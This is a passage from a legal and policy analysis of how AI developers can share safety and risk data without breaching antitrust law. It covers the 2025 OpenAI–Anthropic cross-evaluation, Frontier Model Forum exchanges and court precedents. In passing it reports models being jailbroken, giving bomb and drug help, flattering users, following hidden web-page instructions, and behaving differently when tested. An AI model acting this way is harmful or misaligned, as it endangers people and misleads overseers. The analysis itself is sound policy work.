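Incidents that happen during internal tests, before anyone outside the company has seen the model, are an exception. The capability such an incident reveals may be both the most important warning in the report and the most commercially sensitive fact in it.

### When a risk estimate discloses a plan

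A safety warning such as "Our next model will probably cross this threshold by spring" would also reveal to a rival that there is a next model, roughly when it will be ready and roughly how capable its developer expects it to be. The word "probably" suggests that the developer already has early results. The rival could use all of this in its business planning without knowing anything about the danger itself.

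A developer might tell a rival, "we think there is a 2% chance that someone will use our current model in a serious cyberattack this year". This estimate concerns the future, but mainly the future conduct of criminals. The rival might infer that the developer is worried enough to tighten its filters, but it learns nothing about the developer's next product, including its release date and price. Lawyers who apply the rule of thumb that information about the future is riskier to share should ask whose future conduct the information describes.

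Other estimates fall between these. A developer could predict that some unnamed company will cross the threshold by spring. Outside forecasters publish such predictions too, but a developer makes them knowing its own plans. If four companies put the chance at about 40% and the fifth says 95%, the four will probably guess that the fifth expects to cross the threshold itself. A conditional estimate avoids most of this problem. For example, a developer could say that any model that scores above 70 on the network test could probably also attack a power company. Its rivals can use that to decide how carefully to test their own models, without learning who will reach 70 or when.

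### The OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six models. Each company ran its tests through the other's public API, though both relaxed some of their own filters so that they would not block the other's tests. Both published their findings on 27 August.

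OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

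In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise. They judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models, but were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In simulated conversations, those two models gave detailed help with drug recipes and improvised bombs, in most cases after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned against treating the results as an exact ranking, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

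Very little of what Anthropic and OpenAI learned by testing each other's models would trouble an antitrust lawyer. The models were on sale, and the results were published, so customers could use them to choose between products. A careful lawyer would look at the few things an outsider could not have obtained. Each company saw how the other's models behaved with some filters off. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, so for a while only they had both sets. Avoiding misunderstandings seems a good reason to keep results about released models secret for a short time. It would be a weaker reason if the results had concerned products that neither company had launched.

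OpenAI did have an unreleased model, GPT-5, but it was not part of the exercise. It launched in early August, about a month after Anthropic finished testing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have kept to released models because they feared regulators would look harder at anything else. That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. A developer may not want to show a rival its most valuable secret, and results for an unfinished model can be out of date within days. Practical limits also shaped the exercise. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, which was already public, because it didn't work with the interface that their tools supported best.

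The companies exchanged almost no risk estimates. OpenAI wanted to see what concerning things the models might attempt, and did not try to estimate how likely real-world harm was. Anthropic came closest to giving an estimate when it wrote that it was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models. That judgment was about products already in wide use, so a competitor could not use it for planning.

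### What Frontier Model Forum members share

The Frontier Model Forum has run a continuing information exchange since March 2025, when its six members signed a voluntary agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or attempts to plant harmful examples in training data. The second is threats, such as who is attacking their models and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and the Forum gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples.

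Less is public about what members have sent. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

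A collection of jailbreaks should raise few antitrust concerns, because attackers discover most of these tricks by using models that are already on sale. Information about capabilities would draw more scrutiny, because a capability can be both a risk and a selling point. For example, autonomy is how long a model can work without human help. It matters a great deal to people worried about losing control of a model, and it is also a main reason customers buy AI agents, which they want to do work unattended. If a member disclosed that its unreleased model could run a software project alone for two days, it would be telling rivals about a future product as well as a danger.

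The first sentence of the Forum's 2025 announcement refers to "capability advances", which could mean any improvement in a model. The detailed list in the same announcement and the Forum's later descriptions use "capabilities of concern". This narrower phrase is much easier to defend, although a worrying capability can also be profitable.

The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, among them threat detection, safety evaluations and safety research. Another is the "safe development of models", which lets a member create training examples to close known safety gaps. Of the nine, this use is the closest to ordinary product development, but customers would find it hard to object to because it should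 make products better.

Such limits work well for data that a company can lock away or delete, but less well for facts that people remember. A manager who knows that a rival's next model is far behind can hardly forget it when setting a launch date. The Forum warns that members will share less if they fear "competitive disadvantage". The warning is sensible, but a plaintiff could quote it as an admission that some of the information is commercially valuable.

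### Sharing about attempts to copy models

In 2026 some members began sharing data about rivals who copy their models through distillation. Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony that a developer distills a model by using the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to improve a weaker "student". Developers often do this legitimately, but some do it without permission, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Meserole calls this adversarial distillation when it is done on an industrial scale and outside the provider's terms of service. He argues that the copy acquires the original's capabilities but not its safeguards.

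Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying of their models. According to ICLE's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, they were unsure how much the law allowed them to share. Two months later, Meserole told the House subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The two accounts are consistent if the companies compared signs of copying but stopped before planning a joint response.

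Comparing those signs seems fairly safe, because a rival learns nothing about prices or launch dates from a suspicious network address. But a real customer may send as many questions as a copier, for example when testing several models before choosing one. If three developers discussed that customer and all closed its account, the customer could accuse them of a boycott. Sharing the signs and leaving each developer to investigate its own accounts would reduce that risk.

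Planning a joint response is much more sensitive. The developers might want to cap how many questions a customer can send, hide more of a model's reasoning or offer new models only to approved buyers. Any of these would change what honest customers get for their money. Just Security points out that developers may need to coordinate limits on early access, since a copier can turn to whichever comparable model is easiest to reach. It adds that a court could see such coordination as a restraint on output.

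The companies also have a commercial motive. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in lost profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Copied models can compete with the originals, often at lower prices. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the exchange is meant to protect revenue and that safety is an excuse. Toner recommends concentrating on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. Her reasons are about policy, but the advice also makes sense under antitrust law, because sharing a signal is easier to justify as security if it helps to catch malware writers as well as copiers.

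### How required publication changes the picture

Some risk data is public because the law requires it. At the same hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez said that New York and California had enacted laws requiring AI developers to provide information about their safeguards and publish reports on safety incidents. She added that Illinois legislators had sent their governor a bill that would require outside audits of developers' safety practices. Once a developer has published a fact, rivals learn nothing new when it is shared privately, and customers know it too. A lawyer can start from the published version when working out what the company may safely share.

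But an incident reported to a regulator is not necessarily public. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as generally one-way, from a company to a government authority. A lawyer has to check whether customers can read the report, and when. If a company sends rivals its full internal account a month before the public sees a two-page summary, the summary does little to reduce the full account's sensitivity.

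A developer's published policies can make its private disclosures more revealing. Suppose a developer states in its published safety framework that it will sell any model above a certain danger threshold only to vetted customers. If it then tells rivals privately that its next model will cross the threshold, they will know from the framework that the launch will be limited and that ordinary customers will need another supplier.

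A company may also call information sensitive because publishing it would be embarrassing. Toner warns against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold what governments and the public need to understand the risks. Antitrust can serve as a similar excuse, but the law chiefly targets information that competitors share privately, so a developer cannot easily cite it as a reason for not telling the public about a failure.

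### Safety as something developers compete on

Safety data can be competitively sensitive even after someone has removed the launch dates and customer names, because safety is part of the product. In its report on the joint evaluation, OpenAI also promoted GPT-5, saying it showed "substantial improvements" in areas such as flattery, invented answers and resistance to misuse. Companies advertise such improvements because some buyers care about them. If developers compete on safety, exchanging safety results can weaken that competition, just as exchanging prices can weaken price competition.

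Suppose developer A's safeguards stop 96% of jailbreak attempts, B's stop 90% and C's stop 88%. None of them publishes its figure. A is considering spending $20 million to reach 98% because it doesn't know how good the others' safeguards are. The three then exchange figures privately, and A sees that it is well ahead and cancels the project. The developers agreed only to exchange figures, but A's customers end up with a less secure model than they would have had.

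If customers also see the figures, B and C have to catch up or risk losing business, and A has a reason to protect its lead. Judge Sotomayor made a similar point about the secret salary data in *Todd*. The developers can inform customers without helping attackers by publishing success rates and keeping the jailbreaks themselves private.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of safety. A hospital buying an AI model will pay for one that doesn't invent drug doses. It gains much less from a model's refusal to help a stranger build a weapon, though it may worry about its reputation. Felstead accepts that companies have some profit motive to build safe AI if the market demands it, but fears that fierce competition will push them to neglect safety. If he is right about weapons and loss of control, developers compete fairly little on preventing those dangers, so sharing information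 about them can do less harm to competition. An exchange about invented answers or needless refusals deserves more suspicion, because customers notice both in ordinary use.

A developer that heavily advertises its safety record will find it harder to argue in court that safety results are of no competitive interest.

### One incident report, marked field by field

Developer A has drafted a report on the malware case for other developers, a few days after closing the criminals' accounts. All the details in this example are invented. The markings cover only antitrust, and A's lawyers would also have to check privacy law and A's contracts.

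| Field | What the draft contains | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method | The group split one piece of malware into 14 harmless-looking requests and spread them over 60 accounts | Share | Others need it to recognise the trick, and it reveals little about A |
| Technical traces | Hashed prompts, network addresses and the pattern of sign-ups | Share | They help others find the same group |
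| Model attacked | A's current model, on sale since January | Share | Customers already know about the model |
| Other models affected | The method also works on a model due out on 12 May | Withhold | It discloses a product and a launch date |
| Harm | The malware locked files at two clinics, which the report doesn't name | Share | It shows how serious the attack was |
| Size of the attack | 8,000 malicious requests in one week | Share | It tells others what to look for |
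| Share of A's traffic | 0.002% of that week's requests | Withhold | It would reveal A's total usage |
| Access route | A reseller, named, with 300 business customers | Withhold | A rival could approach the reseller or its customers |
| Time to detection | 11 days | Share after aggregation | It measures the quality of A's monitoring |
| Similar incidents this year | Nine | Share after delay and aggregation | The trend is useful, but A's own count is not urgent |
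| Fix | Examine requests from linked accounts together | Share | Others can build their own version |
| Cost of the fix | Adds 3% to the cost of each request | Withhold | It bears directly on A's prices |
| Training details | 40,000 examples and six days on 500 chips | Withhold | They reveal A's methods and spending |
| Risk estimate | A one-in-ten chance that a similar attack on the current model succeeds within three months | Share | It concerns criminals and a released model |
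| Next steps | A will hold back the May model until the fix is ready | Withhold | It is a product plan, and others might read it as an invitation to wait too |

The lawyer has to read the fields together because numbers that look harmless separately can reveal A's total traffic. If an attack involved 8,000 requests and made up 0.002% of a week's traffic, anyone can calculate that A handled 400 million requests that week. A can therefore share the size of the attack only if it leaves out the attack's share of traffic.

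The other developers lose very little if the May model is left out. Once they have the attack method, they can try it on their own unreleased models without telling A what they find.

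## Whether safety counts as a justification

If a plaintiff proves that an exchange of risk data weakened competition, the developers must show a benefit at the second of the three steps in a rule-of-reason case. They would naturally argue that the exchange makes AI safer. Engineers made much the same argument about buildings in the 1970s, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge had not needed to decide whether it was true. AI developers can probably still use much of their safety argument if they show how the exchange's safety benefits help competition. They will have the most trouble using protection for people who never buy AI as a justification.

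### The engineers and their ban on quoting prices

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants. A rule it adopted in 1964 barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer based on background and reputation. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued the society in 1972.

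The Society's defence was public safety. Engineering fees were about 5% of the cost of construction, but engineers' work determined 50 to 80% of the cost of a typical building. The Society argued, with some plausibility, that an engineer who won a job by underbidding would cut corners on the design, since a wasteful structure is cheaper and easier to design than an efficient one. On a $10 million factory, a client might save $100,000 on a $500,000 fee and end up with a building that was dangerous or cost far more than it should.

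In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the trial judge rejected the Society's safety defense without making findings on whether price competition would lead to bad buildings. The Supreme Court held that no such findings were needed. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Society argued that competition itself was dangerous, which the justices called "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally improves quality and safety as well as price. They added that an exception for dangerous products and services would cover so much of the economy that little of the Act would be left.

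Justice Blackmun wrote separately, and the Supreme Court's official summary lists Justice Rehnquist as joining him. Blackmun feared that the majority had not left "enough elbowroom" for applying the Act to professional services (quoted in Vile, 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*). He thought some ethical rules might be worth having even if they reduced competition. A developer's lawyer would like to cite that passage, but only two of the eight participating justices supported it.

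The Court left the Society free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. The Society still has a code of ethics, which requires engineers to put public safety first and take only work they are competent to do. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends that code as one model for AI. Antitrust law thus allowed engineers to have safety rules, but not to keep prices from clients in the name of safety.

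### Dentists, advertisements and college sport

In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to give insurers X-rays. They argued that insurers would rely too heavily on the X-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court treated this as the same argument the engineers had made, because the dentists were claiming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. It added that insurers compete for patients and so have some reason to care about the treatment patients receive.

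In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold x-rays from insurers, rejecting their argument that insurers relying on x-rays alone might make poor decisions about care. AI developers would be in a similar position if they agreed to withhold safety scores from customers on the ground that customers would misread them. An exchange that gives customers more information has a much better defence.

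The Supreme Court was more receptive to a profession's defense in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). About three-quarters of the state's dentists belonged to the association, which restricted advertisements for discounts and for the quality of care. The FTC condemned the restrictions after an abbreviated analysis, but the Court voted five to four to send the case back for a fuller one. It reasoned that patients can't easily check a dentist's claims, so limits on misleading advertisements might help them choose and thereby help competition. The Ninth Circuit then ruled against the FTC because it had not proved harm.

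Hardly any buyers of AI can test whether a model would leak their files under attack. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues for gentler treatment of professional standards, but its argument works only if the standards correct a market failure, such as buyers knowing less than sellers, and do not directly affect price or output. It is debatable whether a rule against building certain models directly affects output.

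In *Alston*, the Supreme Court cited the engineers' case when it refused to excuse the NCAA's limits for the sake of higher education. But it also noted that the athletes' status as students might be relevant to consumer demand, which nobody disputed. A court that refuses to consider a fact as a social good may therefore still consider it as a reason people buy the product.

The justices also said that a defendant can't put a restraint beyond challenge by renaming it a feature of its product. Developers could not, for example, shield a joint delay by declaring that they sell "responsibly paced AI" and that the delay is part of it. The NCAA had also adopted its limits without considering consumer demand, which made its later claims about demand less convincing.

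### The case against a safety defence

A plaintiff could put these decisions together as follows:

1. A court applying the rule of reason asks whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it.
2. A benefit therefore helps the developers only if it is a benefit to competition.
3. The plaintiff has already proved that the exchange suppresses competition.
4. The developers answer that the exchange makes people safer.
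5. They must mean either that competition produces too little safety, which is what the engineers said, or that the exchange protects people outside the market, which is not a benefit to competition.
6. The safety gain therefore doesn't count, however large it is, and the developers lose.

The argument is valid. After *Alston*, developers would struggle to dispute that only benefits to competition count. They also can't deny at this stage that the exchange does some harm, because otherwise they would have won already and would need no justification. The premise that they must mean one of those two things is weak, because they could also mean that the exchange gives their own customers a better product.

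### Why sharing data differs from banning bids

The Society argued that engineers would do careful work because nobody could undercut them. The supposed gain in safety depended on the loss of competition, so it would disappear as soon as clients could compare prices. The benefit of sharing risk data comes from the information itself. If developer A tells B about a jailbreak and B fixes its model, B's customers are safer even if the two companies then start a price war.

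A lawyer can test any defence the developers offer by asking whether the benefit would remain if they competed as hard as before. If it would, the engineers' case is a poor precedent for the plaintiff. If the developers say that the exchange helps because each can relax once it knows how far behind the others are, the benefit depends on weaker competition, and the plaintiff should win.

Courts accept better products, lower costs and better-informed buyers as justifications. Sustained demand can also count, since the trial court in *Alston* partly accepted that justification from the NCAA. Whether exchanging risk data produces any of these benefits depends on what the developers share.

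### A shared evaluation method

Five developers might each spend $4 million on a test of whether a model can help someone break into computer networks. If they build one test together for $6 million, they save $14 million in total. That saving is a benefit, but a judge will give it more weight if some of the money reaches customers, for example through lower prices or more testing of other dangers.

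Some duplication in safety testing is useful. If one test catches 60% of a model's dangerous behaviours, and a second test independently catches 60%, the two together catch 84%. If developers all replaced their own tests with a common one, they would lose that extra protection, and a plaintiff could argue that they had stopped competing to find problems. The savings from sharing a test are easier to defend if the common test is a minimum and each developer can add its own.

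The stronger justification is that a common testing method lets buyers compare products. If two developers each claim to block 95% of attacks on tests they designed themselves, a hospital can't tell which model is safer. *California Dental* suggests that courts take such problems seriously. But the hospital has to see the results, and a private exchange of scores would let only rivals make the comparison.

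### A shared incident database

A database entry might describe a web page with hidden instructions that make an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger. Every developer that reads the entry can protect its own customers. Few safety benefits come as close to an ordinary improvement in quality, and the developers can prove this benefit with records of which entries led to fixes and how quickly.

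Developers might also argue that the shared database sustains demand, because a business that reads about one company's AI agent leaking files may put off buying from any company. The argument is plausible, but courts rejected most of a similar one from the NCAA for lack of evidence. Developers would need evidence such as sales figures from before and after a well-known incident, or a customer survey by an economist who chose the respondents independently.

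Founding documents that explain what customers get would also help. Safety teams tend to describe such projects as a way to prevent catastrophe. That may well be sincere, but a judge can give it little weight at this step. If the documents also mention customer problems such as leaked files and unreliable products, the developers won't seem to have thought of their customers only after someone sued.

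These benefits would not justify sharing everything in the database. A developer can improve its model by training it to resist known attack methods, but not by learning the name of a rival's largest customer.

### People who buy nothing

The malware in the earlier example locked files at two clinics. If those clinics don't use AI, they are not in any market where the developers compete. The same is true of people who would die in an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because the people who suffer it neither buy nor sell the product.

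Under the rule of reason, defendants can justify their conduct at the second step. A judge who strictly followed *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* would give no weight at that step to the lives that sharing risk data might save. This result is uncomfortable, especially since many people want developers to share the data mainly to prevent mass harm. Lawyers could try several arguments to avoid it.

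AI developers could argue that a disaster would lead governments to ban or restrict AI, so preventing one keeps their products on the market. That could well be true, but the engineers could have made the same argument about a bridge collapse. A court would probably want much more than speculation before accepting this argument.

Developers could also point to benefits in other markets, such as cheaper insurance for clinics, which might follow from fewer attacks. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another under Section 1. In *Alston*, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argued that courts should not accept that trade-off, but the parties didn't pursue the point and the justices expressed no view. For mergers, the Court rejected such trade-offs in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963).

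*United States v. Brown University* (3d Cir. 1993) offers more support for a safety justification. Several elite universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The Third Circuit told the trial court to consider whether the agreement widened choice by making the universities affordable to poorer students. It thus allowed a social aim to be considered as a benefit to consumers. But those students were prospective customers of the universities, whereas the clinics are not trying to buy anything from an AI developer.

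The Brookings commentary goes further and reads the Supreme Court's *Gypsum* decision as support for applying the rule of reason to collaboration "designed to produce public benefit". That seems to read too much into the case. The quoted passage concerns criminal punishment for honest mistakes and doesn't make public benefit a defence to a customer's civil suit. The commentary's advice that companies cooperate on safety without sharing prices or business plans is sounder, because companies that follow it may have no harm to justify.

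When developers share risk data to protect outsiders, their best answer is probably that they compete little on preventing harm to strangers, as suggested above. If that is true, the plaintiff should fail at the first step, before the court considers justifications. This answer fails when the information also reveals a future product. If developer A warns rival B that A's model, due in the spring, could help someone make a pathogen, a plaintiff may be able to show that B used the launch date, and A can't count on a court accepting saving lives as a justification.

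### The Chamber of Commerce panel

Antitrust experts disagree about how far safety can excuse a loss of competition. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the panel it convenes about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and published the answers without attribution. Those answers are only indirectly relevant to data sharing. Panelists could answer either that existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from naked restraints, or that companies need an exemption or guidance.

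One panelist thought the first position conceded too much. As this panelist read it, the position would suppress competition to whatever extent safety required, which would invite agencies and perhaps courts to "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits". The panelist thought the engineers' case arguably forbids such balancing and that the agencies lack the expertise for it. If safety could excuse a loss of competition, people would soon ask to have other social and economic goals treated the same way.

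Other panelists were less worried. One believed that "general rule of reason analysis" could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. In the published excerpts, neither explains how a court should treat an agreement that both improves safety and reduces competition.

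The panelist who objected to balancing seems right about the precedent. But when an exchange of jailbreaks makes products better, a court can count that improvement in the developers' favor without considering any benefit unrelated to competition, so the objection is much weaker against sharing data than against an agreement to slow down. The Chamber doesn't report how many panelists answered, so it is hard to judge how common any of these views is. It also doesn't name the panelists, so readers can't check whether any of them advises an AI company.

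### Whether something less restrictive would work as well

If the developers prove a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a substantially less restrictive alternative would deliver the same benefit. This test, as applied in *Alston*, favours defendants. The trial judge in that case ruled against the NCAA only after finding its rules "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

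For risk data, the plaintiff would probably propose that the developers publish the information, give it to an independent evaluator or report it to the government. Each option suits some kinds of data better than others.

| What developers share | Publication | An independent evaluator | A report to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for released models | Probably as good, and customers see them too | Makes the scores more credible | Helps customers only if officials publish |
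| Jailbreaks that still work | Worse, because attackers can read them | Can test every model, but developers still need details to fix theirs | Too slow unless officials pass them on quickly |
| Warning of an attack in progress | Worse, because it alerts the attackers | Adds delay, but can remove business details | Adds delay, and may never reach other developers |
| Scores for unreleased models | Tells rivals just as much | Probably as good, if each developer sees only its own results | Helps officials prepare without telling rivals |
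| Forecast that names a model and a date | Tells rivals just as much, though customers can also plan | Can check the forecast without telling rivals | Probably better, because officials can act on the date |

For models that have already been released, the plaintiff's best proposal is that developers publish the scores instead of exchanging them privately. Customers can use the scores to choose between products, and each developer can publish without an agreement. Developers that insisted on a private exchange would have to give a specific reason, such as needing a few weeks to correct errors, rather than say they have always kept the scores confidential.

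Developers have a stronger case for sharing data directly with each other when it concerns jailbreaks or live attacks, because a public warning would also reach the criminals and a report to officials may take too long. If a group sends 8,000 malicious requests a week to a developer that nobody has warned, a three-week delay lets the group send another 24,000. A plaintiff who proposed reporting to the government instead would have to show that officials could relay warnings nearly as fast as the developers can.

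The case for using an independent evaluator instead of sharing data directly is strongest when the data concern unreleased models. The evaluator could run the same test on every developer's model and privately tell each developer how its model did and what to fix. A developer might respond that its engineers learn more by studying a rival's results directly, and sometimes they would. But it would have to explain why they need the rival's score and why the evaluator's description of the flaw isn't enough.

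Forecasts with dates are the hardest information to justify sharing with rivals. Officials may need to know that a dangerous capability is likely by spring so they can strengthen defences before then, but a rival can test its own model without knowing when other developers' models will be ready.

The plaintiff can sometimes propose dropping a restraint rather than setting up a different institution. In *Alston*, the Court quoted a leading treatise for the point that if a restraint does nothing for a legitimate aim, a company can serve that aim equally well without the restraint. For example, developers could leave a launch date out of an incident report without reducing safety.

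If the plaintiff cannot offer a workable alternative, the developers will usually win. But in the Ninth Circuit, where the *Buist* subscribers sued, the trial judge must then also weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The appeals court held this in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), though it doubted that the extra step was wise. Even then, the judge weighs only effects on competition, so harm to people who buy nothing is no easier to introduce.

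## Setting up an exchange of risk data

Developers should design an exchange before anyone sends data, because a court may later read the founding documents and the first emails. The design takes eight steps, most of which make the data somewhat less useful. Developers that shared only old averages would have little to fear from an antitrust suit, but they would stop few attacks. Each restriction should therefore apply only to the fields that need it, so that urgent warnings still arrive in time. Developers also have to decide whom to admit, since a rival they turn away can sue them too.

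### Write down the purpose, then the fields

The exchange's stated purpose should be narrow enough for a lawyer to check a message against it, such as "helping members detect and block attempts to write malware with their models." "Improving AI safety" is too broad because it covers almost any conversation about a model. In court, a narrow purpose written at the start is evidence that the members wanted better safeguards rather than less competition. The purpose should also mention the customers who benefit. New dangers may fall outside a narrow purpose. For example, engineers could not use a malware exchange to report that a model behaves differently when somebody is testing it. Members can deal with that by letting counsel approve written additions within a few days.

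The members then list which fields they may share and which they may not, as the lawyer did with the incident report above. They leave out anything on neither list until counsel has reviewed it. This step addresses the nature of the information, a factor courts examine under *Gypsum*. But a form built from these lists has no place for details nobody expected, and an engineer's stray remark is sometimes the most useful part of a report. Adding a free-text box that a lawyer reads before the report goes out is a reasonable compromise, though it may delay the report by a day.

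### Decide who sees the raw data

Engineers at rival developers can send each other full reports directly. This is the fastest arrangement, but also the one most like *Container*, in which box makers asked each other for prices. Alternatively, an outside intermediary can receive the full reports, remove names and business details, and pass on the rest. Recipients then find it harder to work out what any one company is doing, and the developers' staff have fewer occasions to talk about other things.

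Using an intermediary does not guarantee protection from antitrust suits, since DOJ sued both Agri Stats and RealPage. The Atlantic City hotel case is also a reason to keep the intermediary from recommending release dates. Mayer Brown thinks no antitrust theory holds when pricing software analyzes each client's data separately. That view is probably too absolute, but it supports leaving the testing of unreleased models to the kind of independent evaluator described above.

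Using an intermediary reduces the safety benefit of sharing because it delays the data, and its staff may cut a detail whose importance only another developer's engineer would have recognised. A store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would also attract hackers. During an attack, it makes sense to let engineers send the permitted fields directly to each other and copy the intermediary, which keeps a log.

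### Set the delay and the aggregation

Courts worry more when competitors exchange current data or individual companies' figures than when they exchange old data or totals. Developers could address both concerns by delaying all data for 90 days and publishing only totals, but this would defeat the purpose of the exchange. Urgent warnings would arrive too late, and incident counts lack the detail needed to build a filter.

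So the delay should vary by field, as it did in the marked-up incident report. Developers can share attack methods and technical traces immediately, and hold incident counts and detection times for a quarterly or yearly total.

Even a total can reveal more than intended, because each member can subtract its own contribution. If five developers report 20 incidents in total, one that reported 8 can work out that the other four reported 12. It can't tell how those 12 are divided, since there are 455 possible ways. With only two developers, the same subtraction gives the rival's exact count.

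| Developers in the total | Total | Own count | What the developer learns | Possible splits among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 | 8 | The other four had 12 | 455 |
| Three | 20 | 8 | The other two had 12 | 13 |
| Two | 20 | 8 | The rival had 12 | 1 |
| Five, but three of the others have published counts of 5, 4 and 2 | 20 | 8 | The last one had 1 | 1 |
| Five | 8 | 8 | None of the others had any | 1 |

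The last two rows show why a minimum number of contributors isn't enough. An intermediary has to check what members can already look up, including reports that state laws make public, and it should withhold any total that comes almost entirely from one member. The developer with 8 incidents accounts for 40% of the 20, so this total would also have failed the 25% condition in the old healthcare safety zone. Members can also defeat the protection themselves. If two of the five share their counts with each other, they can subtract both from the total to learn the other three's combined count.

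The intermediary could publish a range such as "16 to 25" instead of an exact total. The developer with 8 incidents would then know only that the others had between 8 and 17. But a rise of more than 40%, from 17 incidents to 24, would go unnoticed because both totals are in the same range. Cryptographic methods can let developers compute a total without showing anyone their individual counts, but a developer can still subtract its own count from that total.

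### Keep the data with safety staff

Only people who work on safety and have no part in pricing, sales or product planning should receive the data. An exchange harms competition when someone uses the data to compete less hard, and an engineer who doesn't set prices or launch dates has little power to do that.

Keeping shared data out of launch decisions is difficult because a safety team is supposed to influence them. If the head of safety votes on every release, the company has to choose between keeping the data from its most senior safety expert and letting it into the launch meeting. One solution is for a safety engineer to test a shared jailbreak on the company's own unreleased model and report the result to the launch committee. The committee would learn, for example, that the jailbreak worked in 30 of 50 attempts, but not which rival reported it or how that rival is coping with it.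 The engineer should also be free to say if criminals are already using the method, because managers who don't know this may underestimate the danger.

Some AI developers own stakes in others, which makes it harder to decide who should receive shared data. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27% and notes that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Staff who manage those investments should not see shared data, even if they have no role in their own company's models. An engineer who moves from safety to product planning should lose access the same day and stay out of related launch decisions for some months.

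The exchange's rules should let members report dangers to the government, since an agreement to keep incidents from officials would be very hard to defend. That freedom may make developers less willing to share. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *mythos*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, report that Anthropic shut down access to two new models in June after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. The administration acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to the government. A developer that remembers this may hesitate to send a working jailbreak to a competitor.

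### Have counsel review agendas and records

A lawyer should approve each agenda, attend any meeting about unreleased models and read the minutes afterwards. If a plaintiff later cites a meeting about jailbreaks as evidence of a conspiracy, good minutes can confirm its subject. The minutes should include any awkward remark and any replies to it, because leaving the remark out will look worse if another participant's notes of it turn up in discovery.

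Waiting for legal review can be dangerous when an attack starts on a Friday night. Counsel can approve in advance a short form for urgent warnings, with boxes for the attack method, the technical traces and the fix. Engineers can then send the completed form immediately, and counsel can read it on the next working day. Occasionally a form will include information that shouldn't have been shared, but that seems a better risk than leaving every other developer exposed for a weekend.

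### Leave every release decision to the developer

Each developer should decide alone when to launch, delay or withdraw a model, without telling the others beforehand. It should also keep a dated record of its reasons, drawn from its own tests. These practices protect the exchange from a claim that it was really an agreement to limit output, which could trigger the per se rule.

This step probably reduces safety more than any other. If the safety teams at all five developers privately think that the next generation of models should be delayed, they can't use the exchange to arrange the delay. Each team can advise its own employer, and the companies can jointly ask the government to act. But the exchange can't include the firm commitments that, as Felstead points out, an effective pause needs.

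Members should not have to report promptly what they did about a warning, because the answer might be that they postponed a launch. Without prompt reports, the intermediary can't quickly tell whether its warnings help, but it could ask members six months later and publish only how many had used each warning.

### Audit the exchange and stop it if the purpose drifts

Twice a year, an outside auditor should read a sample of messages, check them against the permitted fields and identify which ones led to a fix. If no member has ever used a field to fix anything, the exchange should drop it, since a plaintiff could argue that members would be just as safe without it. The auditor should also track how the topics of discussion have changed. An exchange about malware might drift into discussing how well each model writes ordinary software, because the same engineers are interested in both.

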